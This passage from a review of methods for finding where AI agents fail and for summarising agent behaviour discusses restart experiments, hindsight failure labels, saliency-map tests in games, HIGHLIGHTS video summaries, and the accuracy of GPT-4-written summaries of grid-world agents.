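The results cover a narrow set of runs, since only 21 of the 150 tasks had sufficiently mixed outcomes. About a quarter of the selected runs could not be replayed exactly, often because a command printed something different each time, such as a random token. The researchers dropped these runs because continuing from a slightly different state would have measured something else.

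Prefix values also depend on the 100-step limit. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent a full 100 steps after each restart in ten of the runs, the largest drop moved later in four of them. Some late drops therefore occur because the agent runs out of time rather than because it makes a bad decision.

The researchers repeated the study with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 60 failed runs. The results for the labels were similar, with 63% showing no drop and 14 of 240 answers naming the decisive step. But 58% of the continuations used up their remaining steps, so this agent's curves are even weaker evidence about individual decisions. Both models belong to the same family and used the same framework.

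Shen and colleagues also report a "point of no return" for every run, the earliest step at which they are confident that the chance of success is below 15%. The name is too strong, because in 4 of the 47 runs the largest drop comes after this point. In two of those 4 runs, the point is step 0, before the agent has done anything.

### Labels made in hindsight

In many datasets of agent failures, people or models assign the labels by reading logs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. They define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Labelling an error as decisive is therefore a claim about what would have happened, but three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs.

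The definition also assumes that the later actions are corrected, so almost any serious mistake could qualify as decisive. A restart is a stricter test because the agent may still make its usual mistakes after the corrected step.

The three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The best automatic method in the original study matched the labelled agent in 53.5% of cases and the labelled step in 14.2%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the failures and found the labels doubtful in 14. In nine of those 14, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so a low score on this benchmark is partly due to doubtful labels.

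*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a successor to Who&When with 12,000 failed runs, but adding more runs does not solve this problem. A program might also score well just by learning where in a run the labels tend to fall, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports how much a method improves on guesses based on position alone.

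Agreement between labellers depends on what they have to decide. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement among three annotators was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators using MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which multi-agent systems fail, reached 0.88 on a similar scale. Sorting failures into types is easier, and two people can agree that an agent ignored a requirement without knowing whether this caused the failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models, too, could give different accounts of a failure even with the same inputs and definitions.

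*Failure as a Process* reports agreement of 0.78 to 0.94 between its two annotators on the labels for 1,184 failed runs. But both annotators reviewed a draft written by the same language model, which could have raised their agreement. An error counts as unrecoverable in the study if the agent did not recover from it in that run, so some of these agents might have recovered on a second try. The paper also reports errors in 71% of successful runs, which suggests that a judge who finds a mistake in a successful run may be right about the mistake and wrong only about its importance.

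The hindsight labels and the restarts give similar typical timings. *Failure as a Process* places the decisive error at a median of step 7, in failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop 28% of the way through a typical failed run. The tasks and agents differed, but both results suggest that many runs go wrong early, well before an error message appears.

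Annotators can also agree because they follow the same rule. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every repeat of an unsuccessful search after the first as contributing to the failure, but the repeats may have used up only a few spare steps. Restarting the agent before and after the repeats would show whether they lowered its chance of success.

### Editing a step and running it again

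Ma and colleagues built a program, DoVer, that tests explanations of failures by changing the suspected step. It divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and suggests what may have gone wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at that point and reruns the system from there three times. If at least two reruns succeed, DoVer counts the explanation as validated. If the agents follow the edited instruction but make little or no progress, it counts the explanation as refuted.

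Across 234 attempts on three sets of question-answering tasks, the program validated 49 explanations, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the program told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, the program could repair three failures that had been inconclusive.

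Editing a step can reveal harmful habits that plain restarts can miss. If an agent always gives the same bad instruction, replacing it shows whether a better one would help. However, a successful edit does not prove that the original step caused the failure, because a good instruction can rescue a run that went wrong for another reason.

Some reruns would succeed even without an edit. In the study by Shen and colleagues, many failed runs still had a fair chance of success several steps in. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that revise the answer at the end of a run, and neither method repaired any of the 26 failures. This shows that going back to an earlier step helps, but an unedited rerun from the same step would be a better control, because the difference between edited and unedited reruns would measure the effect of the edit.

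### Changing the state of a game

Simulators let researchers change the agent's surroundings as well as its actions. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this to test explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a neural network's output. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

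In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often make a tunnel through the wall, and a saliency map may highlight it. A well-known explanation is that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. The highlighting weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's position. This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but it does not settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the researchers measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

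Their second game was Amidar, in which the player moves along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers changed that display, the agent earned fewer points, but the highlighting hardly changed. The size of the drop depended on how the display was changed. The agent's play therefore depended partly on the score display, which no summary of its moves would show.

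They also tested whether the maps highlighted enemies more when they were close. In 1,000 recorded frames, highlighting of one enemy tended to increase slightly as it got closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and highlighting. When the researchers moved that enemy nearer and farther away, the correlation was −0.028. An analyst with only the recording could have mistaken the first correlation for an effect of distance.

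A change to the state can alter more than the researcher intends. Moving the agent, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They recommend changes that keep the feature of interest intact, such as reflecting the whole screen. They also recommend that researchers state in their claims the feature, what the agent has learned about it and the behaviour that should result.

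Later researchers have used altered game images themselves as explanations. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a neural network that makes a minimal change to an image of an Atari game so that the agent chooses a different action. The study tested whether these images helped non-experts identify a flawed agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents another way of generating such images and a further user study. Generated images can suggest what an agent responds to, but they may show situations that the game could never produce. Changing the game itself avoids this problem, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in CoinRun.

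### Testing a pattern from a summary

Suppose an analyst reads in a summary of the maze game that bumping into walls leads to failure. The analyst could save the game just before and just after each bump, run the agent many times from each point, and compare the success rates.

This test requires some randomness in the agent or the game. If both are fully predictable, every continuation of a failed episode will fail in the same way, and no step will show a drop in the success rate. The analyst then has to change an action or the state.

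The analyst should also select episodes regardless of their outcome. In a failed episode, the chance of success falls to zero by the end, so the average step shows a drop whether or not it contains a bump. Over all episodes, these drops cancel the rises in successful ones, because the chance before a step already averages over everything the agent might do next. If the chance of success still drops on average after bumps across all episodes, then bumps are worse than what the agent usually does from the same positions.

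Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% with 80% reliability takes about 80 continuations on each side. An analyst who needs only the average effect can spread these over ten episodes, running eight on each side of a bump in each episode. This takes little compute for a game agent in a fast simulator.

If a summary labels a step as a habitual bump into a wall, the analyst can replace the bump with another legal move and compare the results with those of unedited continuations. This would show whether the bump affects the outcome, but not why the agent does it. To find out, the analyst could remove the wall, or move the key behind it, and see whether the agent still tries to move in the same direction.

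The analyst can also use the results to improve the coding scheme. If bumps barely harm the agent's performance before it has the key but harm it a great deal afterwards, a single symbol for both hides that difference, and the analyst has a reason to split the symbol in two.

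## What people learn about an agent from a summary

Restarts can confirm that a step mattered, but a summary must also give readers a correct idea of the agent. Researchers have asked people whether they like a summary, tested whether seeing it helps them judge the agent or predict its behaviour, and checked whether the summary's claims are true.

A summary can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a summary of the maze game reads "the agent looks for the key because it needs to open the door". Readers may find this clear and satisfying, and it may help them predict that the agent will pick up the key. But if the agent is the one described earlier, which only picks up what lies on its usual route, the explanation is false, and readers will predict wrongly once somebody moves the key. The ratings of the StarCraft summaries and the preference tests of learned segments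 measured only people's opinions of them.

### Showing the moments when a choice matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, made short video summaries of agents playing a version of Pacman. Their program looks for moments when the agent's choice of action makes a large difference to its future reward. It relies on the agent's Q-values, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its usual policy. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

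*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here are some invented values for three junctions in the game:

| Situation | Up | Down | Left | Right | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 905 | 900 | 902 | 898 | 7 |
| A ghost just below | 900 | 100 | 899 | 898 | 800 |
| Ghosts approaching from three sides | 900 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |

The formula ranks the second situation highest, although three of its four moves are fine and any competent player would avoid the other one. The third situation is a harder test of the agent because it has only one good move. Subtracting the second-best value from the best would give 3, 1 and 400, and would rank the third highest. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because agents will never consider the worst one.

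The program processed 50 games played by each agent and kept the five most important moments, each in a 40-step clip. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary, so the video is less likely to show five near-identical escapes from ghosts.

This method needs Q-values, which an action log does not contain. If the agent does not calculate them, an analyst has to estimate them in a simulator, as with the cyber-defence agents.

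What the viewer sees also depends on the agent's estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar values to fleeing from a ghost and walking into one, so the program will tend to leave out the agent's worst mistakes. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may misjudge which states are important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

### Choosing the better player

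To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave them average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people saw highlights, random clips and clips from the start of play. In the second, 48 people saw random clips and both versions of the highlights.

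In the first experiment, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.38 times as high with highlights as with random clips. If 70% of choices were correct with random clips, for example, about 85% would be correct with highlights. In the second experiment, the odds were 3.06 times as high with the ordinary highlights as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with the more varied ones.

Although all the clips were genuine recordings, the opening clips did much worse than the highlights, and were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Participants' comments suggest that the best agent seemed to them to take more risks early on.

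The more varied highlights beat the ordinary ones only on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. This result may depend on very few clips. Participants often mentioned that the summary of the weakest agent included a moment when ghosts caught it, but ghosts catch better players too. Amir and Amir's account implies that everyone saw the same highlights of each agent. If so, adding participants would not average out a lucky choice of clip. Researchers could address this by making several summaries of each agent and showing them to different people.

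Participants' opinions of the summaries did not closely match how well they performed with them. In the first experiment, participants rated highlights as significantly more helpful than the alternatives only for the best agent. In the second, they were no more confident with ordinary highlights than with random clips, although they made better choices with the highlights. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may not realise what it leaves out. They did not ask participants to predict an agent's moves, and a viewer can recognise the better player without knowing what it will do next.

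### When two agents have the same highlights

Two agents can behave identically in their most important moments and still differ in ability. Suppose agents A and B always make the same move when a ghost is close, where a mistake would lose 800 points. When no ghost is close, A chooses a route worth 20 points more than B's 55 times per game. A will then score 1,100 more points per game, about the gap between the two better agents in the Pacman study. Summaries of each agent's five most important moments would not show this difference, because each summary is made without reference to the other agent.

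Amir and Amir suggest comparing two agents by highlighting states in which the agents would act differently. A program could let one agent play and compute what the other would do at each step. When the actions differ, the program could copy the game, let each agent continue from that point, and show both continuations side by side.

Many disagreements will be trivial, such as a choice between two equally good routes, so the program also has to rank them by importance. It could use the agents' Q-values, but one agent may overestimate its own. Comparing the rewards each agent actually collects after the disagreement would be more reliable but slower. Either way, the method needs access to both policies and usually a simulator.

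A summary of where two agents disagree is a poor guide to either agent on its own. If both have the same dangerous habit, the summary leaves it out.

### How people fill in what a summary leaves out

No summary can show every situation, so people have to generalise from the examples they see. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing this. A reader might infer the agent's goal from the examples and work out how the agent would reach it, or find the most similar example and expect the agent to do the same again. Researchers call the computer versions of these methods inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning.

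The two kinds of reader need different examples. Lage and colleagues therefore looked for the set *T* of *k* examples that maximises

ρ(π̂(*T*, *M*), π*).

Here π* is the agent's policy, *M* is a model of how the reader generalises, and π̂(*T*, *M*) is the policy that reader would reconstruct from the examples. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are. A summary that is ideal under one model of the reader can be poor under another.

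The researchers tested this with simulated readers and with 147 people, who each saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. In one task, the agent chose a combination of two HIV drugs based on six medical measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. In the other task, the agent moved around a grid in which the colour of each square determined its reward. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

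| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitator | Simulated goal-inferrer | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV drugs | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV drugs | Goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Coloured grid | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Coloured grid | Goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid task. In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they looked for similar examples, and only one described inferring a goal. People who saw the summary designed for imitation answered about one more of the nine questions correctly, a statistically significant difference. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference in this task.

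The HIV result supports the idea that a summary should suit the way its readers reason, but the choice of test questions probably inflated the measured benefit. Lage and colleagues chose situations in which the simulated readers did well with the matching summary and badly with the other. Across all the situations left out of the summaries, the simulated imitator scored 0.89 with the matching summary and 0.76 with the other, a gap of 13 percentage points. On the nine test questions, the gap was 33 points.

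In the grid task, the 20 people who described inferring a goal scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.27 for the 11 who described imitation. Goal inference may be the better method there, but people who thought harder may have been more likely both to identify the goal and to answer correctly.

Lage and colleagues tested how well people could predict an agent's behaviour from summaries made up of true examples of that behaviour. The average participant got fewer than half of the questions right in both tasks. Some participants thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour.

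### Having a language model write the summary

A written summary can give readers some generalisations they would otherwise have to make themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, used GPT-4 Turbo to describe agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that acted at random. Most agents played MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In one, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a door.

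The researchers wrote rules that turned each observation and action into English, such as a description of where the key is, followed by "move forward". They logged 50 episodes per agent in this form, along with the accumulated reward, and put the log into the language model's prompt. As with any coding scheme, the language model has no access to anything the rules leave out.

The language model was prompted to describe recurring patterns, how the agent makes decisions, its efficiency, and differences between episodes. It also had to work out the agent's field of vision and how this affected its decisions. The prompt included a note that the agent might see only part of the grid.

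The language model wrote ten drafts for each agent. Another model converted each draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the program averaged the ten lists. It then chose the draft fifth closest to this average, because closer drafts tended to be more general and more distant ones more specific. This procedure avoids unusual drafts but does not check any draft against the log, so a mistake that appears in most of the drafts will probably appear in the chosen one.

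Crafter is a longer game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. Its log was too long for one prompt, so the language model summarised five episodes separately and then combined the summaries.

### Comparing the text with experts' descriptions

Six graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning watched a two-minute video of each agent assigned to them and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split the experts' and the language model's summaries into separate points and calculated two scores:

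- Recall is the share of an expert's points that the language model's summary also contains.
- Precision is the share of the language model's points that an expert agrees with.

A partial match counts as half a match. If an expert makes six points and the summary fully matches four and partly matches one, recall is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Across eight agents, average recall was 0.840 and average precision was 0.839.

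These scores show that the summaries agreed fairly well with what experts noticed, but they are weaker evidence that the summaries were true. The experts followed nearly the same instructions as the language model, including the one about the field of vision, so both were likely to cover the same topics. To measure precision, the researchers showed the experts points the experts had not made and asked whether they agreed. Agreeing with a point is easier than noticing the behaviour unprompted. The experts also judged from only a short video.

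A later version of the paper, by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), reports that annotators gave identical scores 70% of the time, but that their agreement was 0.72 after correcting for chance. Such a correction normally lowers the figure, so the second calculation may have given credit for near matches.

All the experts rejected one claim, that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". The agent receives its view of the grid at every step, so "checking" describes a mental act that the log could not show.

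### Errors and invented motives

Some other claims can be compared with what the researchers recorded about the agents. These come from the summaries of the Unlock agent with the wide field of view and of the agent that acted at random in Crafter:

| Agent | Claim in the summary | Comparison with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock | The analysis covers 70 episodes | There were 50 episodes, each with a limit of 70 steps |
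| Unlock | Successful episodes take about 15 to 25 steps | Plausible, since the overall average implies about 17 |
| Unlock | Rewards often come close to the maximum | The average was 0.73, with a maximum close to 1 |
| Unlock | The agent has a limited range of perception | It could see every square in a half-circle in front of it |
| Crafter | It very often takes the "noop" action, which does nothing | It chose at random among 17 actions, so "noop" should make up about 6% |
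| Crafter | Its behaviour is predictable | Its next action was as unpredictable as possible |

The claim about perception probably came from the prompt. Almost the same claim appears in the summary of another Unlock agent, which could see only a 3 × 3 area. Both summaries describe the agent's decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". The two agents differed in how far they could see, but this description would not help a reader tell them apart. The wide-view agent's summary even includes a recommendation to expand its field of vision.

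That summary also suggests that variation in the agent's actions might let it discover better routes. The agent chose its actions partly at random, but it had finished training, so it could not learn better routes from this variation.

The Crafter agent had no strategy, but its summary describes a "poor survival strategy" and a failure to learn from mistakes. This summary had the highest precision of the eight, at 0.929. The experts may have read these phrases as loose descriptions of bad play. But if experts accept such phrases, high precision cannot show that an agent has the strategy or motives its summary describes. Counting the logged actions would show whether the claim about "noop" is true, though the claim might reflect something other than the agent's choices, such as actions that the game replaced.

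Admoni and colleagues also cite performance figures in support of the summaries. For example, they say the Unlock agent's 93% success rate and short episodes support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. An agent could achieve the same figures without doing this. A better check would be to find the steps at which a key or door first comes into view and count how often the agent turns towards it.

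### Readers' preferences and performance

Admoni and colleagues compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 participants. The summaries covered three Unlock agents, the wide-view agent, the short-sighted agent and one that acted at random. Participants first watched two minutes of one trained agent's play. They then answered eight questions about each kind of summary, rating qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy on a seven-point scale. The written summaries scored higher on all eight, and 75.5% of participants preferred them.

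In a second task, participants saw either written or video summaries of all three agents and had to match each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. The formats may still differ, because with about 96 people per group, and if about 80% answered correctly, the study would miss a difference of 10 percentage points more often than not. People who read the summary of the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident than those who watched the video summary, but not significantly more accurate.

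The study measured preference and the ability to recognise an agent. Recognition is easier than prediction because a reader can match a summary to a video using one distinctive habit. The accuracy ratings have the same weakness as those in the StarCraft study.

Several participants liked the written summaries because they seemed to explain the agent's reasons. One said the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as a rule to turn right at every wall. The agent was a small neural network, and nobody had programmed that rule into it. The language model had described a pattern in the log, and the participant mistook this pattern for the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

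The researchers could test how much people's preference depends on accuracy by giving some participants a well-written summary of the wrong agent. If people liked it almost as much as a summary of the right one, their ratings would be poor evidence of accuracy. To test how well readers can predict behaviour, they could place a key several squares ahead of the wide-view agent and ask readers what it would do. Readers who believed the claim that its perception is limited might expect it to wander until it got closer, but an agent that can see and use the distant key should head straight for it.
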